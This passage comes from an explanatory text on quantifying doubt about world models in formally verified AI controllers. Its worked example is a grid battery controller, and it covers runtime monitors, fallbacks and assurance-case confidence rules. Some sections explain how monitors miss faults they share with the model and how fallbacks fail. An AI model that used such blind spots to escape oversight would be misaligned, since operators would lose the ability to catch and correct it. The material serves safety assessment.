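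Each specification in a benchmark of 161 probably gets less care than the single specification for a power grid. The 50% rate is therefore not an estimate of d for the grid, but it is a good reason not to start with an estimate near zero.

If two reviewers search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much they both missed. Two AI agents audited the specifications in *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software. One flagged 33 specifications and the other 30, with 25 on both lists. The second agent found about 76% of what the first had found. If it also found 76% of all the faults, there were about 40 in total, of which the two agents together found 38. This estimate assumes that the agents find faults independently. Some faults are easier to see than others, and two AI agents may well miss the same ones, so the true total is probably higher.

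### Comparing the model with the grid

The assessor can also test the world model itself, as grid engineers have done for decades. Their results show that even a standard model can be inadequate. In August 1996, a blackout in western North America affected more than seven million people. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the sequence of events with the region's standard model. The simulation did not match the recordings until they had made several changes to the model and its data. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the region then required power plants to test their equipment, with updates every five years, and used the results to check the models.

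The equipment has since changed. Solar farms, many wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, whose behaviour depends heavily on software settings. *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), an alert from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, describes major events since 2016 in which grids unexpectedly lost more than 15,000 megawatts of generation. Planners had not predicted these events, and later studies could not reproduce them. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, reports that none of the models could recreate how about 1,700 megawatts of such plants behaved in a 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas. The battery controller's world model describes the same kind of equipment, so the controller's engineers have to show why their model is better.

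Suppose they pick 3,000 moments from the grid's records. For each one, they start the world model from the recorded conditions and check whether its prediction is as precise as the blackout claim requires. It is, every time. If the true mismatch rate is p and the comparisons are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is

(1 − p)^3000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At any higher rate, the engineers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch, so 0.001 is a 95% upper limit on the mismatch rate. In general, after n independent comparisons without a mismatch, this limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

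Independence is hard to achieve. For example, 3,000 consecutive five-minute readings cover only about ten days. If weather and demand vary so little within a day that each day counts as only one independent comparison, n is 10 and the upper limit is about 26%.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the sample. If the grid comes close to a cascade of failures in one hour out of 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 hours has a 74% chance of containing none of those hours. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from cryptographic software that AI agents wrote and verified. A specification for an algorithm called FrodoKEM fixed one quantity at two bits, which was correct for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The verifier accepted every proof and the software passed its tests on the smallest version, so the mistake showed up only in tests on the larger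 versions.

Even a representative sample cannot match the precision of the proof. At a mismatch rate of 0.001 per hour, the model would still make wrong predictions for about nine hours each year. To show by comparison alone that the chance of a mismatch in any year is below one in a million, the engineers would need about three million years of records without a mismatch.

### Allowing for the gap

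Real comparisons usually show some disagreement, and engineers can try to describe it instead of just counting it. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a standard way to do this. In a simplified form:

observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The *discrepancy* is the part of the difference between predictions and measurements that would remain even with the best possible settings and perfect instruments. It can vary with conditions, so a grid model might be accurate in mild weather and increasingly wrong as the lines heat up. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown function and estimate it from the data, along with the model's settings. If engineers leave it out, they may make the model fit by choosing wrong settings, and the model may then fail in new conditions. But engineers often can't tell from the data whether an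 error comes from a wrong setting or a discrepancy. Far from the observed conditions, the estimated discrepancy depends mostly on what they assumed about it at the start.

Engineers can also include a limit on the gap between the model and reality in the proof. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) measures how far a robot departs from its simulation and finds a margin that holds with at least a chosen probability. It then verifies the controller against the simulation plus that margin. The grid engineers could prove their bound for every grid that stays within a certain distance of the model's predictions, just as they can prove it for any demand up to a ceiling.

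The simplest margin is the largest gap in the sample, and the rule of three applies to it. After 3,000 independent trials, the engineers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of future gaps under the same conditions will be larger. That could be very useful for a robot that performs a short task. But if each day on the grid counts as one trial, the gap could exceed the margin about once every three years. That is far too often to support a proof bound of one in a million per year, unless nearly all of those larger gaps are harmless.

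### Why a mismatch rate is not yet d

NERC (2025) compared the settings that owners reported for 150 inverter-based plants with the settings in the models of the wider grid. The setting that determines whether a plant responds to changes in the grid's frequency matched in 87% of cases. The settings for how strongly the plant responds matched in only 30% of cases for high frequency and 46% for low frequency.

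The assessor can't convert any of these percentages directly into d. A plant that responds slightly too strongly may make no difference to whether a blackout spreads, particularly if the engineers proved their bound for a wide range of responses. One large battery that responds in the model but not in reality could matter a great deal. Some mismatches may not be errors in the model, since many owners had trouble finding out their own settings. To estimate d, the assessor has to check whether the blackout claim would still hold given each mismatch.

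The model may also have faults that no comparison so far could have revealed. Suppose the batteries' protection software disconnects them all at once when the voltage falls below a certain level, and the voltage has never fallen that far since installation. If the engineers don't know about this behavior, their model will omit it and still match every recording. The Castle Bravo model similarly omitted the effect of lithium-7, and no check of the reactions it did include would have revealed the omission.

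Bayes' rule shows how much a clean set of comparisons should reduce the doubt. Let d₀ be the assessor's doubt about the world model before the comparisons, and let m be the chance that an inadequate model would pass them all. If an adequate model always passes, the doubt afterwards is

d₁ = d₀m / (d₀m + 1 − d₀)

If d₀ and m are both 0.1, the doubt falls to about 0.011. If m is 0.5 instead, the doubt falls only to about 0.053. More comparisons of the same kind reduce m at first, because they catch rarer mismatches. They cannot reduce it below the share of inadequate models whose faults never appear in the sampled conditions, so once m reaches that share, another million hours in ordinary conditions would give the assessor almost no new information.

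### Asking experts

No data set supplies d₀ or m, so people who know power grids have to estimate them, and people are often too sure of their estimates. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones. The later values fell outside the published margins of error much more often than they should have. Skilled physicists measuring well-defined quantities still underestimated their errors. An assessor judging a world model has a vaguer question to answer and gets much less feedback.

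Agreement among experts gives only limited protection against a wrong model. Ord and colleagues note that for more than 30 years scientists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46. They also warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. This is a danger when a developer writes the world model for its own controller.

Structured elicitation is meant to reduce these problems. Typically, an organiser defines the quantity precisely and each expert privately gives an estimate and a range. The experts then see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Roger Cooke's method adds test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges on those questions are reliable and informative.

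Test questions can expose serious overconfidence, but they are much less useful for checking a doubt as small as 2%. An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture about 18 of the true values, and one who captures only ten is clearly overconfident. But an expert who claims to be 98% sure of each of 20 statements, and is right only 90% of the time, has a 12% chance of getting them all right. By the rule of three, an expert would have to get about 150 independent statements right, with no errors, to show with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 2%. Even then, the test questions would cover only things that somebody already knows, and much of d comes from things that nobody has thought of.

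Experts are probably more useful for finding faults than for estimating a percentage. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting a risk assessment between a team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a team of devil's advocates that tries to show there is a danger. For the battery grid, the devil's advocates would list ways to cause a blackout that the world model leaves out. If two teams of devil's advocates worked separately, the assessor could use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many ways both teams missed.

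### A range for the battery controller

Since d also covers the specification, the proof checker and the installed system, the assessor estimates each part separately. The values below are invented, but each has a reason.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the world model before comparisons (d₀) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance that an inadequate model passes every comparison (m) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
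| Doubt about the world model after comparisons (d₁) | 0.0026 | 0.011 | 0.079 |
| Doubt about the specification | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Doubt about the checker and the installed system | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Model doubt (d) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total risk per year, with h = 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The value of d₀ is high because inverter models have a poor record in real disturbances. The assessor lowered the middle value because the engineers tested every battery on site and proved their bound for a wide range of settings. For the values of m, the assessor assumes that the comparisons include recordings of past disturbances as well as ordinary days. The assessor adds the three doubts to get d, and this sum is slightly too high if two faults can occur together.

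The range for d is therefore 0.005 to 0.10, with 0.02 as the working value. If h stays at 0.05, the yearly risk of a blackout is between about one in 4,000 and one in 200. The doubt about the specification is only 0.007 because two separate teams have audited it and it describes a single kind of event. A reviewer who thinks that one in ten specifications would still have a serious fault after such an audit would replace 0.007 with 0.1, which would raise the working value of d to about 0.11.

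In the high column, most of the doubt comes from the world model, and more comparisons on ordinary days would barely reduce it. Staged faults, in which engineers disconnect a line or a battery and record the response, would test the model in conditions closer to a blackout. If a successful series of these tests cut the high value of m from 0.20 to 0.05, the high value of d would fall from 0.10 to about 0.05.

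## Estimating and limiting the harm if the model is inadequate

The harm if inadequate, h, affects the total risk as much as the model doubt does. It may also be easier to lower, because engineers can limit the damage from a faulty world model without first finding the fault.

### Why h is hard to justify

Retraction rates and bug counts show how often careful work contains faults, but neither they nor the proof show how often those faults hurt anyone. The assessor also has to average over faults that nobody has identified yet. These difficulties are probably why people so often leave h out, as they did in the collider debates. Assuming the worst case, h = 1, avoids having to estimate h but puts the battery controller's risk at one in fifty per year.

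Near misses can give a rough first estimate of h. Suppose the assessor finds 30 occasions when similar grids behaved in ways their models had not predicted, and none led to a wide-area blackout. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such an occasion leads to a blackout is about 10%. If a grid with an inadequate model has one such occasion every two years, h is at most about 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 per year, which is the value the assessor uses. But people and older software were running the grids on those occasions. An AI controller might respond to a surprise by making it worse, and the record would contain no examples of that.

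### What determines h

Some faults in a model barely affect safety. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave once it has entered. In the model, the system has a 90% chance of staying safe. The real system can make two moves that the model lacks. One is between two states inside the safe group and doesn't change the chance of staying safe. The other leads out of the group and reduces that chance to zero.

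Model doubt, d, excludes faults that leave the proven bound intact. But a fault that raises the real risk from one in a million to two in a million counts towards d as fully as one that makes a blackout likely. Only h reflects the difference between them.

The possible harm also depends on how much the controller can do directly. Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that an AI system's response that would be harmless as advice can be consequential when it directly initiates a payment. The grid company could fit hardware that limits how much power the controller can switch at once. Operators run grids so that they survive the sudden loss of a large power station. If the limit is well below that loss, even a badly mistaken controller would be unlikely to start a cascade by itself. The limit works even if the world model is inadequate, unless the engineers used the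 same model to choose it.

The harm also depends on how soon the error shows. If the batteries lose capacity faster than the model predicts, engineers have weeks to notice. A cascade can spread across a region in minutes or less, so a check every five minutes could easily come too late.

Early warning helps only if there is something safe to do next. The grid operators can freeze the batteries' output and go back to balancing supply and demand with older software. This is a good fallback, but operators who have rarely done the job in recent years may be slow. Switching a controller off is not always safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the paper that set out the general approach, gives the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. It calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

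Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that a pilot cannot fly them without constant corrections from a computer. Unlike a car, which can pull over, such an aircraft has no safe state to switch to in mid-air, so a warning that the computer's model is wrong would barely reduce h. The designers would have to rely on wide margins or a second flight computer (a later section considers verified backups). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. That would limit the aircraft's exposure only if the period ended while it was on the ground.

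### Checking the model during operation

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks a system while it operates. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses monitors to check whether the real system is still behaving in a way that the verified model allows. A monitor that checked only whether the system was still safe would raise the alarm too late, for example when a tank was already overflowing.

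Their main example is a water tank with capacity m. A controller measures the water level x and chooses a flow f into or out of the tank, and it makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. The model allows any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overfill before the next choice. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the modelled tank never overflows, and then derive the monitor in three steps:

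1. They write a logical formula stating that the model has at least one run that leads from one set of sensor readings to the next.
2. A theorem prover simplifies the formula. It replaces the endless control loop with a single cycle, solves the differential equation for the water level and eliminates the unknown quantities.
3. The prover discards every condition that it can show is always true. The conditions it cannot prove in advance become the monitor, which tests them on real readings.

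With a plus sign for the later reading and t⁺ for the time since the last choice, the result for the tank is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The first condition tests the controller's choice, the second tests the physics, and the others test that the level is never negative and that the controller ran on time. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a state the safety proof covers and every pair of successive readings passes, the tank is currently safe. In practice, the model has to allow for sensor error and small disturbances, or the monitor would raise constant alarms.

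They add two more monitors. A controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect, and a prediction monitor tests whether the command would remain safe until the next cycle even if the physics differed from the model by a stated amount. If either test fails, the system switches to a fallback action that they have also proved safe in the model.

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for models of cars, trains and a ground robot as well as the tank. Their newer tool automatically produced four controller monitors, each a formula of 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which a computer can evaluate very quickly. In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe command after four seconds. Later, water began to flow in slightly faster than the model predicted. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the commands were fine, but the monitor for the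 whole model detected it at the next check two seconds later. The fallback then kept the tank from overflowing, though only because the disturbance was small. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the method to produce verified executable code and tested it on an ordinary commercial robot.

No monitor of this kind can guarantee safety if the real system can depart from the model by any amount between two readings. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a stated maximum departure within one cycle. In effect, the monitor lets this weaker assumption replace the assumption that the model is adequate. The assessor should find the weaker assumption easier to believe, but any remaining doubt about it still belongs in d.

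The tank's model describes what can happen but not how likely it is. The battery controller's proof depends on probabilities, so it needs another kind of check. If equipment faults cluster during heatwaves, each fault is still possible according to the model, and a monitor like the tank's would raise no alarm. Henzinger and colleagues present a monitor for this case. It scores the model's probabilities for each next state against the state then observed, and keeps a running average of the scores, with a margin of error that holds at every moment with a chosen probability.

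Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on eight standard models that they had deliberately corrupted. When they inverted the probabilities, the monitor needed on average about 29 to 52 observations to show that the corrupted model was worse than the true one. When they added small random errors, it needed about 71 to 105 observations in five cases and was still inconclusive after 1,000 in the other three. Grid engineers would not have the true model to compare with. They would also wait much longer for evidence about rare faults, because the monitor can score those predictions only in conditions where the faults might occur. A weighted version of the monitor gives more weight to moves that would undermine the safety proof. In the example with the two missing moves, it exposed the mismatch sooner than the unweighted version.

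Most proofs rest on several assumptions, and monitors may be unable to determine with certainty whether each one holds. *Confidence composition* combines the monitors' estimates into one figure. Engineers first write a logical formula stating which combination of assumptions is enough for the proof to apply. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor so that an assumption rated at 80% holds about 80% of the time. They combine the estimates with a function that suits the formula. Mathematical bounds limit how miscalibrated or overconfident the combined figure can be. In two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and successfully predicted safety violations.

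Suppose the proof for the battery grid needs demand to stay below its ceiling, the batteries to respond as modelled and the sensors to be accurate. The probabilities of these assumptions, estimated from the monitors, are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is the product, about 0.941. Without independence it is still at least 0.94, because the probabilities of failure add up to only 0.06. Independence matters far more when only one of two assumptions needs to hold. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that both fail is 0.01 if they fail independently but 0.1 if they always fail together.

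The combined figure estimates 1 − d at each moment, but only for the assumptions that someone thought to monitor. The operators could take over whenever the figure falls below a chosen level.

### The battery controller with a monitor

Suppose the company adds a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous mismatches between the model and the grid, and the fallback to human operators then succeeds 95% of the time. Together they prevent 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the blackouts that an inadequate model would otherwise cause. The new value of h is

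0.05 × (1 − 0.855) = 0.00725

With d still at 0.02, the total risk is 0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.00725, or about 0.00015 per year. The risk has fallen from about one in 1,000 to about one in 7,000, although the proof and the world model have not changed.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, divides this kind of protection into three probabilities: that a monitor detects the failure, that someone then intervenes in time, and that the intervention contains the harm. The 95% for the battery controller combines the last two. For example, the operators might act in time 97% of the time and succeed in 98% of those cases. Separating the two is useful because they require different evidence. Surprise drills can show how fast operators respond, but judging whether they can stop a cascade that has already begun requires evidence about the grid.

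The developer should be able to state exactly what each check does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks for the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to confirm the event. For example, a check on the grid might compare each battery's commanded and measured output every second. If they differed by more than 5%, the system would freeze the battery's output within two seconds and call an operator.

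False alarms can cancel much of the benefit. In the simulations in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the system would have stayed safe anyway. Suppose this happens 20 times a year on the grid, and each handover to the fallback has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout. The handovers would then add 0.0002 to the yearly risk of a blackout, more than the remaining risk of 0.00015. Most of these false alarms would occur while the model was adequate, so the proof has to cover the handovers too. Otherwise a handover could cause a blackout even while the model was adequate, and q would no longer limit the risk.

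### Faults that the monitor shares with the model

The 90% detection rate is the least secure number in the calculation. A monitor derived from the world model tests only the quantities in the model, and *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that better calibration cannot make up for missing variables. If the batteries have a low-voltage cut-off unknown to the engineers, every reading matches the model until the voltage reaches that level. The batteries' output then drops to zero and the monitor detects the mismatch at once, but the grid has already lost all of them.

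The monitor cannot detect a faulty specification. If the specification ignores the neighbouring region, the controller can set off a cascade there while the model predicts every reading correctly. The assessor attributed 0.007 of the 0.02 total model doubt to the specification, and the monitor does not reduce the risk from that part.

The fallback may fail for the same reason as the controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the fallback and the check on a command. If the operators' screens show estimates from the same faulty model, the operators may take over promptly and still do the wrong thing.

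The table adds these problems one at a time. It assumes that without a monitor, h would be 0.05 for every kind of fault, and that the monitor still catches 90% of the faults in the checker and the installed system.

| Assumption | h | Total risk per year (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| 90% detection and 95% fallback success for every fault | 0.007 | 0.00015 |
| As above, but specification faults go undetected | 0.022 | 0.00045 |
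| Half of the world-model faults also go undetected | 0.034 | 0.00068 |
| The fallback also succeeds only 60% of the time | 0.040 | 0.00080 |

In the last row, the monitor and fallback remove only about a fifth of the original risk. An assessor who accepted the developer's figure of 0.00015 would in that case underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

The company can make monitoring more independent by adding a second monitor with its own sensors. This monitor could measure the grid's frequency and voltage on both sides of the regional border and trigger the fallback at fixed thresholds set without using the world model. It would react later than a monitor that compares each reading with a prediction, but it could catch faults that the engineers did not anticipate. It should also be simple. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) works through an example of a monitor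 with an AI sensor, and keeps AI out of the part that decides when to intervene because that part requires more confidence than the sensor.

An outside team should also design its own test of the detection rate. Suppose the team introduces 60 dangerous faults into a detailed simulator and the monitor catches 54 in time. That is 90%, but with so few faults the 95% lower confidence limit is about 81%. With detection at 81% and the fallback still at 95%, the total risk would be about 0.00023 per year. The team should include failed handovers among its tests, as *Towards Safe World Models* recommends, because a drill in which the operators' screens and telephones all work gives little evidence about what would happen when they fail.

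## Recording and combining doubts in an assurance case

The model doubt for the battery controller combines separate doubts about the world model, the specification, and the checker and the installed system. Developers usually give the assessor an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. The assessor has to find the doubts in it, because developers rarely list them.

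Assurance cases about safety, or *safety cases*, spread in Britain because detailed safety rules had worked poorly. In the 1970s, a committee observed that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and were often out of date when they took effect or soon afterwards (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). With safety cases, operators in some industries had to assess their own risks and explain why their precautions were adequate. Regulators then had to decide whether each explanation was good enough.

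### Where a case relies on the model

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, observed that safety cases commonly mixed arguments that a system was safe with reasons to trust those arguments. Developers included anything that might bear on safety, so the cases grew long and rambling and their weaknesses were easy to miss. Hawkins and colleagues proposed two linked arguments instead. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The *confidence argument* gives reasons to believe the safety argument.

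The two arguments are linked at *assurance claim points*, which mark where the developer has inferred one claim from others, cited evidence, or relied on background information such as a list of hazards. At each point, the developer gives grounds for the assertion, identifies gaps in knowledge about it, and argues that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap can be acceptable because filling it would probably not reveal contrary evidence, or because the rest of the safety argument barely depends on the assertion.

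In the worked example, the safety argument for an insulin pump relies on the pump's design document, so one claim point concerns whether that document accurately describes the pump. A word processor might have corrupted the file, someone might have cited the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump. The developer can answer the first doubt by saying that nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and that tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong description.

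The world model describes the grid much as the design document describes the pump. One gap in the evidence for the battery controller is that the voltage has never fallen low enough to show how the batteries' protection software responds. It is hard to argue that contrary evidence is unlikely, since equipment of this kind has surprised planners in past disturbances. The point also matters to the safety argument, because losing all the batteries at once could start a cascade. The developer therefore needs to address the gap. Hawkins and colleagues list four options: change the design, restrict how the system operates, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Testing one battery at an artificially low voltage would be an example of the last option.

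A large case contains too many assertions to treat them all this way, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers may have to concentrate on those that matter most for reducing risk. They base their claim that the separation helps on their own preliminary experience. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations and tools would, and lists confirmation bias as one of the current weaknesses. Separating the arguments does not remove that bias, because a developer who has already decided that the world model is fine can write a confidence argument as one-sided as the safety argument it supports.

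### Model adequacy as a sideclaim

Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. A world model may appear there only in a context box, which links a phrase in the argument to details kept elsewhere. Graydon, in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, warns that the definitions of these boxes allow several interpretations, which may lead to misplaced confidence in safety. One reader may think the box only identifies the model file, while another thinks the developer has vouched for the model.

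Assurance 2.0 removes this ambiguity by stating such conditions as claims. Each step of the argument leads from one or more *subclaims* to a *parent claim*. A *sideclaim* states the conditions under which the step is sound, such as that a model is faithful or that two tests are independent. The subclaims and the sideclaim together must entail the parent claim. A developer could write the sideclaim as another subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

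A formal proof enters an assurance case as evidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat the proof as a calculation that engineers perform outside the case. Its result supports a claim that a program satisfies its specification, and further claims cover the methods and tools.

The sideclaim need not state that the model is true. *Understanding* (2026) relates Assurance 2.0 to the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls assumptions that are useful but not strictly true "felicitous falsehoods". Models contain many of them, and a developer can justify them in a sideclaim. For the battery grid, the sideclaim is that the model is adequate for one claim about blackouts. In this form, the case looks like this:

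| Part of the case | Statement | Support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On the real grid, the controller causes a wide-area blackout with probability at most one in a million per year | Everything below | 0.02 |
| Subclaim | In the world model, the installed controller meets the specification | Certificate, review of the checker, check of the installed software | 0.002 |
| Sideclaim, first part | The world model is adequate for the top claim | Comparisons with recordings, tests of every battery on site | 0.011 |
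| Sideclaim, second part | The specification covers every blackout that the top claim covers | Two separate audits | 0.007 |

Most of the doubt about the model belongs in the sideclaim for the step from the modelled grid to the real one. If a case is less clearly organised, an assessor can read down from the top claim and mark each place where the subject changes. If the subject changes from "the grid" to "the model" with no stated condition, the developer has not argued for any particular value of d.

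The table also contains two kinds of probability. Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability *internal* if it is part of a claim, like the one in a million in the top claim, and *external* if it expresses someone's confidence that a claim is true. They suggest that a case could use internal probabilities for chance in the world and external ones for ignorance, as the battery case does with q and d.

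### Rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby require reviewers to judge the argument logically sound before anyone assigns probabilities. Reviewers must also first search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and the developer must refute each one or show that it poses negligible risk. The assessor then assigns probabilities to the evidence and assumptions and combines them, step by step, up to the top claim.

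The right way to combine them depends on how the subclaims support their parent. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three subclaims that have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Every subclaim must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | Every subclaim must be true, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
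| Conditional chain | Every subclaim must be true, and each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Weighted partition | Each subclaim covers a separate share of the concerns | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Containment | One subclaim deals with every concern that the others deal with | Largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Each subclaim supports the parent in a different and independent way | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

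In the chain, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if both of the others are. (Bloomfield and Rushby's printed sum for the weighted partition swaps the last two weights, which would give 0.86, but their result of 0.865 matches the order shown here.)

The doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.45 down to 0.003, a factor of 150, depending on the rule used to combine the doubts. Changing a subclaim's confidence from 0.85 to 0.9 would affect the result far less, so an assessor should check the rule first. The assessor can suppose that one subclaim is false and ask whether the others would still support the parent claim. If they would not, multiplying the doubts is the wrong rule.

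In the battery case, the top claim loses its support if any one of the three lower statements is false, so the assessor was right to add the doubts to get 0.02. If the doubts are independent, the product of the confidences is 0.989 × 0.993 × 0.998, or about 0.9801, which leaves a doubt of 0.0199. The two results are nearly equal because the doubts are small, so the assessor may as well use the sum, which doesn't require the doubts to be independent.

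Both rules give ever lower figures as a case grows, largely regardless of how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend them for general use but now recommend them only in special circumstances. Essential conditions like those in the battery case seem to be one such circumstance.

The battery controller's fallback has a 95% success rate once the monitor has detected the mismatch. Because that rate is conditional on detection, multiplying it by the monitor's 90% detection rate gives the exact probability that both succeed, without assuming independence.

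#### Diverse subclaims

The product of doubts gives the highest figure in the table and needs the strongest assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that a fault might activate. Testing supports the claim with 95% confidence. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it, supports it with 90%. Each method eliminates some of the concerns about the claim, and the concerns that both eliminate should count only once:

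confidence = 0.95 + 0.90 − (overlap)

If the methods are independent, static analysis eliminates 90% of whatever testing eliminates, so the overlap is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Confidence in the claim is then 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.995. Multiplying the doubts gives the same result, since 0.05 × 0.10 leaves a doubt of 0.005.

This step also has a sideclaim, that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 0.995 by 0.9 and get about 89.5%. They say that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

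But 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing provided alone, and adding a second method should not reduce confidence. The multiplication treats a false sideclaim as if it removed all support for the parent. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the test results would still give 95% by the containment rule. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%, so the 89.5% is best read as a cautious lower limit.

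Full multiplication suits the battery case much better. If the world model is inadequate, the certificate doesn't support the claim about the real grid, and neither does anything else in the case. An assessor should therefore ask, for every sideclaim, how much support the main claim would still have if the sideclaim were false.

Whether subclaims are independent matters most when confidence in each is low. For two subclaims at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could range from 49%, if they eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a graph of which quantities depend on which, when the dependencies are complicated. A proof and a test campaign that share a specification are an obvious case for one, but someone who understands the system has to build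 the network by hand.

#### Separate shares of the concerns

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a weighted partition supposes that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the three parts cover all the risk without overlapping gives 89.6%.

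If the third subclaim has an 80% probability of being true, and the parent claim requires all three subclaims to be true, then the parent claim cannot be more than 80% probable. The 90.5% average makes sense only if exactly one of the three cases will arise. For example, an assessor may want the chance that a safety system works the next time it is needed, which will be in a heatwave, a storm or ordinary weather. For a claim that the controller is safe in all three kinds of weather, adding the doubts is the safer choice.

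### Implausible results from confidence calculations

Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, examined 12 published methods of calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories of evidence that track more than a single probability, and one used weighted averages. The methods usually came with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible, and they found a counterexample for nine of the 12. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third's example was not suited to this test.

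In Graydon and Holloway's most striking counterexample, one method starts from 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the known hazards and 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, and gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Someone almost certain that the list omits hazards would hardly be 86% sure that the system is safe. The result stays high because the method uses a table of probabilities that gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete. The method's inventors had called that table very arbitrary.

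A world model that leaves out a mechanism for blackouts is much like a hazard list that leaves out a hazard. If a developer used this method for the battery controller, the top claim would still look well supported even if the model were almost certainly inadequate.

In other counterexamples, strong evidence masks weak evidence. For a system with 21 hazards, one method gave the safety claim a score of 0.801 when all the evidence was good, and 0.765 when the evidence about one hazard had collapsed. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. Another method rates a hazard log by questions such as whether a different person checked it, so two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn the highest rating by working separately and attending relevant workshops.

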